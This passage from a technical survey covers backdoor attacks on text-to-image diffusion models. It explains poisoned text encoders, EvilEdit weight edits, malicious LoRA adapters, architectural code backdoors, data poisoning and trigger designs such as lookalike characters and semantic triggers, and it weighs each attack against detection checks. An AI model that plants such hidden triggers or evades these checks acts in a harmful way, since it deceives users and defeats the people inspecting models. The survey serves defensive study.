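$$L=\underset{w}{\mathrm{mean}}\;d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)+\beta\;\underset{v}{\mathrm{mean}}\;d\big(E(y),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between text vectors, $w$ is a clean prompt, $v\oplus t$ is a prompt with the trigger in it, and $y$ describes the target. The first term preserves normal behaviour, the second plants the backdoor, and $\beta$ balances the two. Because the teacher's outputs serve as the correct answers, the attacker needs a collection of English text but no pictures, labels or original CLIP training data.

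To change only one attribute of the image, the attacker sets $y$ to the original prompt with the attribute in place of the word that contains the trigger. The picture might turn black-and-white, for example, while the rest of the scene stays the same. Struppek and colleagues found that this sometimes failed on subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

The altered text encoder still worked well. Paired with CLIP's unaltered image encoder, the original text encoder correctly classifies 69.8% of the pictures in a standard ImageNet test, and this figure fell only slightly after Struppek and colleagues planted 32 backdoors. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, later repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion to compare it with their own. After 64 seconds of training, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, and the FID rose from 16.16 to 17.11.

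One backdoored encoder can affect several products. Struppek and colleagues put the encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search tool without further changes. They ran the same query 32 times with a different trigger character each time, and the tool returned pictures close to the 32 targets.

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), which introduced a rival attack called BadT2I, argues that an encoder backdoor does not affect the diffusion process and so has limited control over the image. This describes the limit fairly, because the altered encoder can only steer the denoiser toward images it can already generate. Struppek and colleagues accept that a backdoor fails if the generator cannot produce its target. An attacker still has a wide choice of targets when the generator was trained on a large part of the web.

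The encoder is also one of the easier parts to check. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses CLIP's published encoder, so the weights can be compared with a trusted copy, and any difference needs an explanation. A different checksum alone is weaker evidence, because saving the same weights in another format or at lower precision also changes it. Replacing a suspect encoder with the official one removes the backdoor, since the attack changes only the encoder.

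A backdoored replacement encoder is harder to detect if the publisher says the encoder was deliberately improved. A checker can then run a long list of prompts through the original and replacement encoders and look for any prompt whose two vectors differ far more than the others do. This works only if the list includes the trigger. The list can practically cover all the common lookalike letters, but not every possible phrase.

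### A few pictures and a new phrase

Personalisation teaches a generator to draw one particular thing, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of pictures. The user pairs the pictures with a phrase such as "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a rare made-up word. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned this into an attack by pairing the phrase with pictures of something else. If the phrase is "beautiful car" and the pictures show a Chow Chow, the model learns to draw that dog whenever a prompt mentions a beautiful car. The target can be one specific dog or politician rather than a broad class.

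Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training and publishes the finished model. They used four to six pictures per target and a single V100 graphics card. They compared two common personalisation methods, which store what they learn in different places:

- Textual Inversion adds an entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it. The denoiser doesn't change, so the new vector has to describe the target in terms the denoiser already understands.
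- DreamBooth keeps the existing dictionary and text encoder and trains the denoiser to respond differently to the phrase.

Textual Inversion makes the attack more reliable than DreamBooth does. It adds "beautiful car" as a single new entry with its own vector, while "beautiful" and "car" keep their old ones. Huang and colleagues tested this method on two trigger phrases with five kinds of target and measured success rates of 99% or 100% each time, using CLIP to classify the results. DreamBooth's success rates ranged from 44% to 100%. It has to teach a denoiser that already knows what a car is that a phrase containing "car" sometimes means a dog, so the result depends partly on chance.

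DreamBooth also damaged the rest of the model. Huang and colleagues prompted ten models backdoored with each method to generate ordinary objects, such as a backpack or a clock, and measured how often CLIP recognised the object. With Textual Inversion, the average recognition rate was at least 99% for every object, compared with 94% to 100% for the clean model. With DreamBooth, it fell to between 6% and 43%, low enough that users would soon notice something was wrong.

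The pictures also have to be consistent. When Huang and colleagues mixed one or two dog pictures with pictures of the object named in the phrase, Textual Inversion almost never produced the dog. When five of the six pictures showed the dog, it produced the dog at least 98% of the time. A user who accidentally includes one wrong picture is therefore unlikely to create a backdoor this way.

A single made-up word is easier to notice as a trigger than a phrase. After Huang and colleagues tied "[V]" to a particular drinks can, prompts for a "[V] car" produced cars with a texture like the can's. If a checker sees the surface of one object on an unrelated one, the prompt may contain half of a trigger.

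A backdoor inserted through Textual Inversion adds an entry to the model's dictionary. The dictionaries of popular base models are public, so a user can find every addition by comparing the suspect model's dictionary with the original. Huang and colleagues thought a user would struggle to find the new entry among tens of thousands of old ones, which is true of someone who has only the suspect model. An added entry made of ordinary words is especially suspicious, because the standard dictionary already covers those words. Users of a hosted service can't see the dictionary, and Huang and colleagues offer them no good defence.

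### Editing the cross-attention weights

In each of the denoiser's cross-attention layers, a matrix $W$ turns a text vector $c$ into a key or a value. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the trigger's vector gives the same keys and values as the target's vector, the denoiser will draw the target. Their attack, EvilEdit, changes these matrices directly, without any training pictures. It looks for a new matrix $W^*$ that minimises

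$$\lVert W^*c_{tr}-Wc_{ta}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert^2$$

where $c_{tr}$ is the trigger's vector and $c_{ta}$ the target's. The first term makes the trigger behave like the target, and the second penalises changes to the matrix. A problem of this kind has an exact solution that a computer can calculate in one step, much as a formula gives the best straight line through a set of points. Rearranging the published solution shows what the edit adds to the original weights:

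$$W^*-W=\frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this difference by another word's vector $c$ gives the effect on that word. The word moves towards the target in proportion to $c_{tr}^{\top}c$, its overlap with the trigger. A word whose vector is at right angles to the trigger's doesn't move, while one with a vector of the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 moves 80% as far as the trigger. This explains why, when Wang and colleagues used "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a gun as the target, "cat" or "beautiful" alone could also produce the gun. They fixed this by adding a term for each word in the phrase that penalises any change to that word's keys and values.

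Wang and colleagues report that the edit takes one second and changes 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters. They say a consumer graphics card is enough, although they ran their experiments on an A800, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, an image classifier labelled all 1,000 test images from Stable Diffusion as zebras. The FID was 16.29, compared with 16.16 for the clean model. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5%. To use a picture as the target instead of a word, the attacker must first find a text vector for it with Textual Inversion, which took about five minutes.

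The 100% figure comes from one short prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat", and other groups have measured less. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, got 98.3% with a different judge. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 80% for its own version of the attack. Wang and colleagues report that the backdoor's success rate after 1,500 steps of further fine-tuning is up to 90% in their introduction, but up to 80% in their results section. Either way, a user cannot count on a short round of fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

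Wang and colleagues say their method would work on any other text-to-image diffusion model, but they tested it only on Stable Diffusion. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together in joint attention layers, so the method needs to be tested separately on those models.

Later attacks on the denoiser need less compute or are harder to recognise. *BadBlocks* (2025) trains only selected blocks of the denoiser, so the attack can run on consumer hardware, and *STEDiff* reports that conventional backdoor training contains a lot of redundancy. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) alters cross-attention to respond to a meaning instead of a fixed word.

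A checker can detect EvilEdit by subtracting the official denoiser's weights from those of the suspect model. Only the key and value matrices will differ. If the trigger has a single vector, as EvilEdit's formula assumes, the difference in each matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row. In the simplest version of the attack, that row is a multiple of the trigger's vector, so the checker could in principle identify the trigger by comparing the row with the vectors of known phrases. A low-rank difference alone does not prove bad intent, because merging a harmless adapter into a model also leaves one.

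### Adapters that pass as harmless

All the routes so far require the victim to accept an altered part of the main model. With a malicious adapter, the victim can download the base model from its official source, confirm the checksum and still end up with a backdoor. A LoRA file stores pairs of thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the software adds their product to an existing weight matrix:

$$W'=W+BA$$

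People share large numbers of adapters, files that add a character, an object or a style to an image model, on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Lyu and colleagues built an adapter that works as described but also contains a backdoor. In their main test, a model with the adapter draws a car when the prompt includes "car", but a cat when it includes "cool car".

Lyu and colleagues first tried training an ordinary LoRA on a mixture of correct and mismatched pictures, but the success rate was only 5.4% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 4.9% on the larger SDXL. They explain that "car" and "cool car" have very similar text vectors, so the two sets of pictures push LoRA's few trainable weights in opposite directions. Chou and colleagues had also found in their LoRA experiments that triggers worked badly when they barely changed the text vectors.

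Lyu and colleagues' method, MasqLoRA, therefore changes the vectors first. The adapter modifies the text encoder as well as the denoiser, and its training loss includes the term

$$(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's vector and the target's, and $s_n$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's vector and the harmless word's. The term is smallest when the trigger's vector points the same way as the vector for "cat" and the opposite way to the vector for "car". A further adjustment gives more weight to the early denoising steps, when the picture's overall layout forms.

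With these changes, the success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over three targets (cat, dog and plane) and judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On harmless prompts, images matched the text slightly less well than with a clean adapter (a CLIP score of 31.42 versus 32.36). Lyu and colleagues also hid unsafe content behind six artistic styles, with lower success rates of 75% to 88%.

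Users often load several adapters at once, which could disturb a backdoor. Lyu and colleagues stacked up to four of their malicious adapters on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. Image quality also fell. They did not report results for the more common case of one malicious adapter among several harmless ones.

A malicious adapter is hard to check because no clean original exists for comparison. The backdoored adapter for Stable Diffusion v1.5 had 28 million parameters and the harmless one 11 million, but size is a weak clue because harmless adapters also vary in size. Changes to the text encoder are also a weak clue, since Lyu and colleagues say that adapters commonly modify it.

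Lyu and colleagues propose a more direct test. The checker pairs the adapter's main concept with common adjectives, such as "car" with "cool car", and measures how similarly the model represents the two phrases with and without the adapter. In their demonstration, a harmless adapter hardly changed the similarities, while the malicious one sharply reduced the similarity between "car" and "cool car". The test needs no generated images, but it relies on the trigger being a common word close to the adapter's subject. They give no false-alarm rate for it. Ordinary use may also expose a poorly tuned attack. When they put too much weight on the loss term above, prompts for a plain "car" began to produce cats.

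### Altered code

A model is also a program, and a program can contain a backdoor while every trained weight keeps its original value. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, added a small calculation to one layer of the text encoder:

$$\tilde h=h+T(x)\,s$$

The layer's normal output is $h$. The function $T(x)$ equals 1 if the prompt $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, so a clean prompt passes through unchanged. The steering vector $s$ pushes a triggered prompt towards the attacker's concept. To find it, Briglia and colleagues averaged the layer's output over prompts that mention the concept, did the same for prompts that don't, and subtracted:

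$$s=\lambda(\mu_{\text{concept}}-\mu_{\text{benign}})$$

The code adds the concept's direction to $h$, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and leaves the rest of $h$ in place, so the picture usually keeps its original scene. The attacker doesn't train the model and needs only a set of prompts and the ability to publish or alter the code that other people run. Fine-tuning doesn't change the part that recognises the trigger, because that part has no trainable weights.

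Briglia and colleagues tested three image generators with nudity and violence as the concepts. The trigger was a Cyrillic "о" in the word "of". They took 10,481 ordinary captions from the COCO dataset and used another model, InstructBLIP, to judge whether each picture showed the concept. Without the trigger, InstructBLIP found the concept in under 1% of each generator's pictures. The table gives the percentages with the trigger.

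| Generator | Text encoders altered | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP and T5 | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 | 90.5% | 91.4% |

These results extend the evidence beyond the Stable Diffusion versions used in most other attacks, and the newer models were more affected. Briglia and colleagues suggest that more expressive text encoders may amplify the effect. Their comparison can't establish this, because they altered both T5 and CLIP in the newer models but only CLIP in the oldest. The results also vary with the prompts. On a set of just 44 prompts, the share of FLUX.1 pictures judged to contain nudity rose from 13.6% to 75.0%, a smaller increase than on the COCO captions.

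This attack changes the weight file because Briglia and colleagues store the steering vector alongside the trained weights, as a constant that the software saves and loads but never trains. A checksum of the whole file would therefore change, but a comparison of only the trained weights would show no difference.

Altered code can reach a victim through a setting in Hugging Face's software that lets a model's publisher run their own code when a user loads the model. Many legitimate models require this setting, so a request to switch it on is not much of a warning. A victim can also install the altered code as a supposedly faster version of a known model, or receive it as a dependency of another package.

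Reading the code is an unreliable defence. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models, BLIP and Qwen3-VL, which interpret images instead of generating them. The backdoor made up between 1% and 1.5% of each file. Before any warning, eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored version for Qwen3-VL, ten preferred it for BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. The group was small and had little time, but a real checker would have a harder task because they would first have to find the right file.

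Automatically comparing the publisher's code with the official source is much more reliable than reading it, because the comparison lists every changed line. Loading the weights with the official library instead of the publisher's code is safer still. This removes the added calculation, and the software will often report the stored steering vector as an unexpected entry. If no official version exists, the checker has to read the code. One warning sign is a middle layer that receives the prompt's token IDs, because such a layer normally works on vectors and rarely needs the IDs.

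### Training data alone

A data supplier has less control than any attacker above, because the victim chooses and runs the training method. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack, known as BiBadDiff, on a diffusion model. It copies the BadNets method for classifiers. In one experiment, they stamped a small pattern on pictures of objects other than garbage trucks and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the real garbage-truck pictures unchanged and trained Stable Diffusion on the mixture with the ordinary loss.

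The dataset was ImageNette, which has ten classes, and the poison rate was 10%. When Pan and colleagues asked the trained model for a garbage truck, a separate classifier sorted the 1,000 results as follows:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, with the pattern | 54.0% |
| Garbage truck, with the pattern | 19.4% |
| Wrong object, without the pattern | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, without the pattern | 26.1% |

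Prompts for other objects worked normally, and the FID was almost the same as a clean model's (22.88 compared with 22.91). Pan and colleagues call the high share of patterned pictures "trigger amplification", since 73.4% is far above the 10% in the training data. It is more useful to compare the 73.4% with the share among training pictures labelled as a garbage truck. If the ten classes are about equal in size, poisoned pictures make up roughly half of that group, so the model raised the share from about a half to nearly three quarters. Someone checking a dataset should count suspicious pictures caption by caption, because pictures that are rare in the whole dataset can still make up much of one subject.

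BiBadDiff is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because the user never has to supply the trigger pattern stamped on training pictures. A plain request for a garbage truck sets off the bad behaviour, so anyone who tries that prompt a few times will notice. At a poison rate of 1% the damage is less obvious, because most of the generated pictures that contain the pattern then show the right object.

SilentBadDiffusion, a later attack designed to cause copyright infringement, comes closer to a true backdoor. The attacker divides a protected picture into its visual elements and spreads them over separate training pictures, each with a caption describing the element it contains. None of these pictures has to look much like the original. After fine-tuning, a prompt that combines the descriptions leads the model to reproduce the protected picture. Someone who compares each training picture with the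 original could therefore miss the attack.

Comparing weights does little to reveal poisoned data, since any training changes the weights and the victim has no clean version of the same model. The evidence is in the training pictures and captions. Pan and colleagues propose using trigger amplification to detect poisoned datasets. This offers some help, because a pattern scattered through a large dataset may be easier to see in a batch of generated pictures.

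### Known cases and what each check can reveal

None of these studies reports a backdoored image generator found in circulation, so the evidence comes from laboratories. The marketplace attack described by Lyu and colleagues and the look-alike download address described by Struppek and colleagues are both hypothetical scenarios. Briglia and colleagues cite a real supply-chain compromise of LiteLLM, a software library for working with language models. It shows that attackers tamper with trusted AI software, but it did not involve an image backdoor. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance because, according to Lyu and colleagues, the main model-sharing sites generally have no dedicated process for finding backdoors in adapters.

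In the table below, "yes" means the check would reveal a change from a trusted copy. The check would not show whether the change is malicious, because legitimate fine-tuning also alters files.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What to inspect | Checksum | Weight comparison | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | A clean encoder and a collection of text | Text encoder weights | Yes | Yes | No |
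| Textual Inversion | A base model and a few pictures | Token dictionary and added vectors | Yes, if the dictionary came with the model | Yes, as an added entry | No |
| DreamBooth | A base model and a few pictures | Denoiser weights, and pictures of ordinary objects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross-attention editing | The denoiser's weights, no data | Key and value matrices | Yes | Yes, often with a low-rank pattern | No |
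| Malicious adapter | A base model and a small dataset | The adapter file and its effect on common phrases | No, since no clean original exists | No, for the same reason | No |
| Altered code | The ability to publish or change model code | Model code, dependencies and unexpected entries in the weight file | Yes, if it covers the code | Only if it includes stored constants | Unreliable by eye; a comparison with official code works |
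| Training data alone | The ability to add pictures and captions | Pictures grouped by caption, and samples from the trained model | Only with a trusted copy of the dataset | No | No |

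## What a trigger can look like

An attacker who has found a way to insert a backdoor must still choose a trigger. It can be in the starting noise, the prompt, an uploaded picture or a map that guides the composition. The attacker must consider whether people will notice it, whether ordinary users will supply it by accident, and whether it will still work after software has processed the input. Software sometimes rewords a prompt before splitting it into tokens, and it may resize, crop or compress a picture.

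An attacker wants a trigger that goes unnoticed, survives rewording and is rarely typed by accident, but these aims conflict. An ordinary phrase is less noticeable in a prompt than a strange word, but innocent users are more likely to type it. A trigger that survives rewording also activates the backdoor for anyone who happens to type a reworded version.

### One prompt, several triggers

The table adapts one sentence, "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly", to each kind of text trigger.

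| Kind of trigger | The prompt | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | The cat in the yard chased a butterfly mignneko | An invented word at the end |
| Look-alike character | The cаt in the yard chased a butterfly | The "a" in "cat" is Cyrillic |
| Whitespace | The cat in the yard chased a butterfly | An extra or invisible space |
| Common phrase | The beautiful cat in the yard chased a butterfly | One ordinary adjective |
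| Sentence structure | The cat in the yard ran after butterflies | The order of the word types |
| Meaning | The cat in the yard chased a butterfly | Nothing |

A tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into pieces from its vocabulary, so a rare word reaches the text encoder as an unusual sequence of tokens. *BlackMirror* (2026) gives the example of "[V]", which makes a backdoored model draw a cat instead of the dog described in the prompt. Hardly anyone types such a word by accident, but a person or language model tidying up the prompt is likely to delete it.

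A look-alike character remains distinct from the Latin letter after tokenisation because the computer stores the two under different codes. The look-alike is lost if someone retypes the prompt with Latin letters or if software replaces foreign look-alikes with them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, combined this replacement with other small edits to the prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the success rate of two look-alike triggers fell from 100% to 0%. The risk of accidental activation depends on the user's language, since someone writing in Russian routinely types Cyrillic letters. Some published examples are easier to see than their descriptions suggest. *BlackMirror* describes the "ô" in "a phôto of a dog" as not visibly altering the text, but a careful reader would notice the accent.

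Whitespace would be even harder to see, but there seems to be little research on using it as a trigger for image generators. CLIP's tokenizer reduces a run of spaces to one and converts capitals to lower case, so a double space or an odd capital never reaches the text encoder. Some tokenizers remove zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen, but others pass them on, so a checker should look at the token IDs as well as the printed prompt. Checking both is not enough if the attacker has altered the code that handles the prompt, because that code can read the text before the tokenizer does.

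### Ordinary phrases and rewording

EvilEdit, which edits cross-attention weights directly, used "beautiful cat" as a trigger for a zebra. The phrase looks innocent, but whether it works depends on the rest of the prompt. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested four attacks on Stable Diffusion with short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and with longer captions from the COCO dataset. Most attacks succeeded nearly every time with short prompts and much less often with long ones, and EvilEdit's success rate fell to zero. The example sentence about the beautiful cat might therefore produce an ordinary cat. One likely reason is that CLIP's vector for a word depends on the words before it, so a longer sentence can give the phrase a different vector from the one the attacker edited.

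The effect of rewording a trigger depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In the 2024 experiments, a model with a Textual Inversion backdoor drew a dog for "beautiful car" but a car for the misspelt "beautful car". That attack ties the target to a single dictionary entry, which the misspelling doesn't match. EvilEdit also changes the model's response to nearby phrases. Chew and colleagues found in 2025 that "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for "cat") still produced the attacker's target, a zebra. For another EvilEdit trigger, "mb pen", the success rate was 100% after words were replaced with synonyms and at least 99% after a language model paraphrased the prompt. But "mb" has no obvious synonym, so some of the rewritten prompts may have kept half of the trigger.

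"Latte coffee", a trigger planted with the VillanDiffusion method, was even harder to remove. Chew and colleagues had GPT-4.1 replace phrases in the captions with others that would look similar in a picture but were further away in meaning, such as "beige beverage". The model still produced the target for 73% of the rewritten captions when scored with GPT-4o, and for 81% when scored with CLIP. With the rare word "sks" as the trigger, the same rewriting reduced success to 3%. If the rewriting did remove "latte coffee", people who never type that phrase will also see the target, which will make the backdoor easier to discover.

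### Sentence structure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, used sentence structure as the trigger. They searched a collection of real users' prompts for structures that hardly ever occur. Their main choice was article, noun, preposition, article, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "The cat in the yard ran after butterflies" fits this pattern, but a sentence on any other subject could fit it too.

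Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder to treat matching sentences as the target description, but to respond normally when words in those sentences were swapped, added or deleted. The trigger is therefore deliberately fragile, and changing the example to "The small cat in the yard ran after butterflies" should switch it off. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, matching sentences produced the target 97.5% of the time, and FID rose only slightly, from 19.08 to 20.82.

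*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* later reported less favourable results for the attack, with a success rate of 66.2% and an FID of 48.70, compared with 24.49 for a clean model. Such a large loss of image quality would give a checker reason to suspect the model even without finding the trigger. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often ordinary prompts activate the backdoor, but the rare structure they chose should keep the number low.

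### When the meaning is the trigger

SemBD, a semantic-level attack, can use an ordinary sentence as its trigger, with nothing added to it. In one experiment, "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" makes the model generate an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, and so does "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard". The trigger is the combination of a subject (the cat), an action (chasing), an object (the butterfly) and a scene (the yard). The wording can vary as long as all four are present.

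SemBD changes the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit, but it trains them on a set of sentences that share one meaning. Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices and $W$ its altered version. Leaving out the weights that balance keys against values, the training loss is

$$L=\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_{ta}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert Wp_j-W_0p_j\rVert^2$$

Here $c_i$ encodes one version of the trigger sentence, $c_{ta}$ encodes the target description, and $p_j$ encodes a fragment such as "the cat in the yard". The first term makes the model respond to every version of the trigger sentence as it would to the target description. The second keeps its response to fragments normal.

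The backdoor also responds to paraphrases that were not in the training set, because the text encoder gives sentences with similar meanings similar encodings. If $c$ and $c'$ are two such encodings, then

$$\lVert Wc-Wc'\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert c-c'\rVert$$

so a small difference in the encodings causes only a limited difference in the keys and values. This explains why close paraphrases work, but it doesn't show where the trigger stops working, which only testing can reveal.

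GPT-5 wrote 100 new versions of the trigger sentence for the test. All of them produced the target on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and on SDXL the success rate averaged 99.8% over six random seeds. The backdoored v1.5 model had an FID of 23.83, slightly better than the clean model's 24.49. The success rate stayed above 90% after further fine-tuning on clean pictures.

The next table shows how often the target appeared when the prompt had something missing or changed.

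| Change to the meaning | Example | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | That kitty moved across the yard | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | The cat is in the yard | 0.0% | 2.0% |
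| Similar meaning | A dog in the yard chased a butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | People at a beach watching a kite | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the second term of the loss, incomplete prompts produced the target about 80% of the time. With it, the reported overall rates were 3.0% on v1.5 and 5.7% on SDXL, but the test prompts were the same kind of fragments used in training. The complete sentences in the table are a harder test, and several of them produced the target much more often. On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts about a butterfly with no cat still produced the target.

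These figures also leave out the most obvious accident, in which a user sets off the backdoor because they want a picture of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a more unusual scene, but a reader is then more likely to notice the prompt.

A filter that looks for odd tokens will find nothing here, because every word in the prompt is common. The trigger doesn't depend on any particular word either, since "kitty" can replace "cat" and "pursued" can replace "chased". Correcting the spelling or replacing foreign characters doesn't change the meaning, so the trigger remains. Deleting the yard from the prompt would usually stop the attack, but the user would no longer get the requested picture.

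More elaborate detectors, which examine how the model responds to a prompt, also did badly. The four tested flagged 2.0% to 25.8% of triggered prompts. On a clean model they raised alarms for 5.4% to 18.7% of prompts, so many of the apparent detections could be false alarms. The semantic trigger was only part of the reason for the low detection rates. SemBD's targets also contain several objects, which spreads the model's attention over more words. When the target contained only one object, the two detectors that examine cross-attention flagged 98% and 100% of triggered prompts. A backdoor whose trigger no word filter would catch can therefore still be easy to detect from the model's internal response.

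### Patches and watermarks in a picture

Editing and inpainting models take images as input, so an uploaded image can contain the trigger. BadDiffusion used a stop sign, a visible patch that a person can spot and cut out. *TooBad* (2026) instead uses an optimiser to compute a less noticeable pattern, which it blends over the whole image.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, made the trigger with existing watermarking tools, each a neural network that hides a 100-bit message in a picture's pixels. They trained InstructPix2Pix, the editing model described earlier, to follow the user's instruction when the picture is ordinary and to return one fixed image when it is watermarked. The poison rate was 10%. In the table, a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means that the watermarked picture matches the original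 more closely.

| Watermarking tool | PSNR | Attack success rate | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 37.9 | 55.2% | 11.4% |
| StegaStamp | 31.9 | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| RoSteALS | 28.4 | 89.4% | 0.3% |

The VINE watermark changed the pictures least and worked worst as a trigger. The denoiser receives an uploaded picture only as a compressed latent, so a watermark that barely changes the latent is hard for it to detect. Chen and colleagues measured that StegaStamp changed the latent most, and it also had the highest success rate.

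Chen and colleagues describe the StegaStamp and RoSteALS models as comparable to the original, but the two models' clean edits resembled the input pictures slightly less. The similarity score was 0.822 for the original model, 0.759 for StegaStamp and 0.745 for RoSteALS.

The watermarks usually still worked as triggers after JPEG compression, with success rates of 85.1% for StegaStamp and 87.3% for RoSteALS. Success fell to 19.7% and 3.2% after cropping and resizing, to about 20% for both after blur, and to below 2% for both after rotation. With the StegaStamp model, compression also caused 8.3% of clean pictures to produce the target, compared with none before compression. This could help a checker find the backdoor, but only if they test the editing model on compressed pictures.

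Chen and colleagues also suggest using the watermark to protect pictures. An owner could add it to a picture before publishing, so that anyone who tried to edit the picture would get the fixed image instead. This would work only in editing models that contain the matching backdoor.

### Artistic style

A trigger can also be a quality of the whole picture. In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the trigger, so the attacker can activate the backdoor by uploading a picture of anything in that style. They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 and on Realistic Vision v4.0, at a poison rate of 5%.

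Ordinary backdoor training failed to plant the backdoor and damaged the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed what the denoiser predicts for triggered pictures. Instead of the noise, it learns to predict $x_t-i$, the difference between the current noisy latent and the target's latent $i$. The sampler then subtracts a fraction $c$ of this prediction. Leaving out a scaling factor close to 1, the result is

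$$x_t-c\,(x_t-i)=(1-c)\,x_t+c\,i$$

so each step moves the picture part of the way towards the target. They trained this behaviour only for the last steps, when little noise remains. When they included the earlier steps, the model mistook noise for the trigger and produced the target for every input.

The success rate was 61.5%, much lower than for most other triggers. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the base models, which don't always keep the input's style well enough to trigger the backdoor. Adding a separate module that enforces the style made the attack more reliable.

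Elijah and TERD, two defences that try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, detected none of the attacks, even though Zhang and colleagues gave them 50 examples of triggered pictures with their prompts and targets. Both defences assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern, but two pictures in the same style need not share any pixels.

Zhang and colleagues give no false activation rate, a serious omission for this trigger because Van Gogh's style is popular and many users would upload such pictures with no bad intent. The backdoor also activates when a text prompt asks for the style. Zhang and colleagues present this as an additional strength of the attack, but it also gives innocent users another way to discover the backdoor.

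### Altered maps in ControlNet

ControlNet is an add-on network that guides a diffusion model with a map of the desired composition, such as its edges, depth or human poses. The software usually computes the map from a picture the user supplies. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) placed a company logo in the bottom right corner of some training pictures, covering 10% of the image. They then paired the edge maps of these pictures with a sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe target image. The trained ControlNet responded to the outline of the logo regardless of the text prompt.

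Lapid and Dubin trained on sets of 1,000 pictures and tested on 100. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier labeled the output unsafe and CLIP scored it as similar to the target. The table shows the success rates at three poison rates.

| Pictures | Base model | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
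| ImageNet objects | Stable Diffusion v2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion v2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

The paper's conclusion gives a success rate above 90% at a poison rate of 1%, but the results support this in just two of the four settings. More poison didn't always help. For faces on Stable Diffusion v2, success fell from 98% to 74% when the poison rate rose from 1% to 5%. The small test set can't explain a drop that large, so the success rate probably varies a good deal between training runs.

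The experiment gives this attacker more control than the stated threat model does. Lapid and Dubin say that the attacker supplies data and takes no part in training, but they stopped training early if the backdoor reached 100% success on a validation set, which a data supplier could not do. The results are therefore better evidence about an attacker who publishes a poisoned ControlNet, which is the case Lapid and Dubin expect users to encounter.

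A faint logo was enough to activate the backdoor. Lapid and Dubin describe the logo as almost imperceptible up to 30% strength, and in three of the four settings the attack reached its full effect by 40%. The logo was still clear in the edge map at 10%, because edge detection can turn a slight change in brightness into a distinct line. The backdoor hardly ever worked when the user set ControlNet to less than 40% of its normal influence on the picture.

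Lapid and Dubin do not report a false activation rate. They claim that clean outputs match those of an unpoisoned model, but they give no quality scores for an unpoisoned ControlNet.

### What a checker can see

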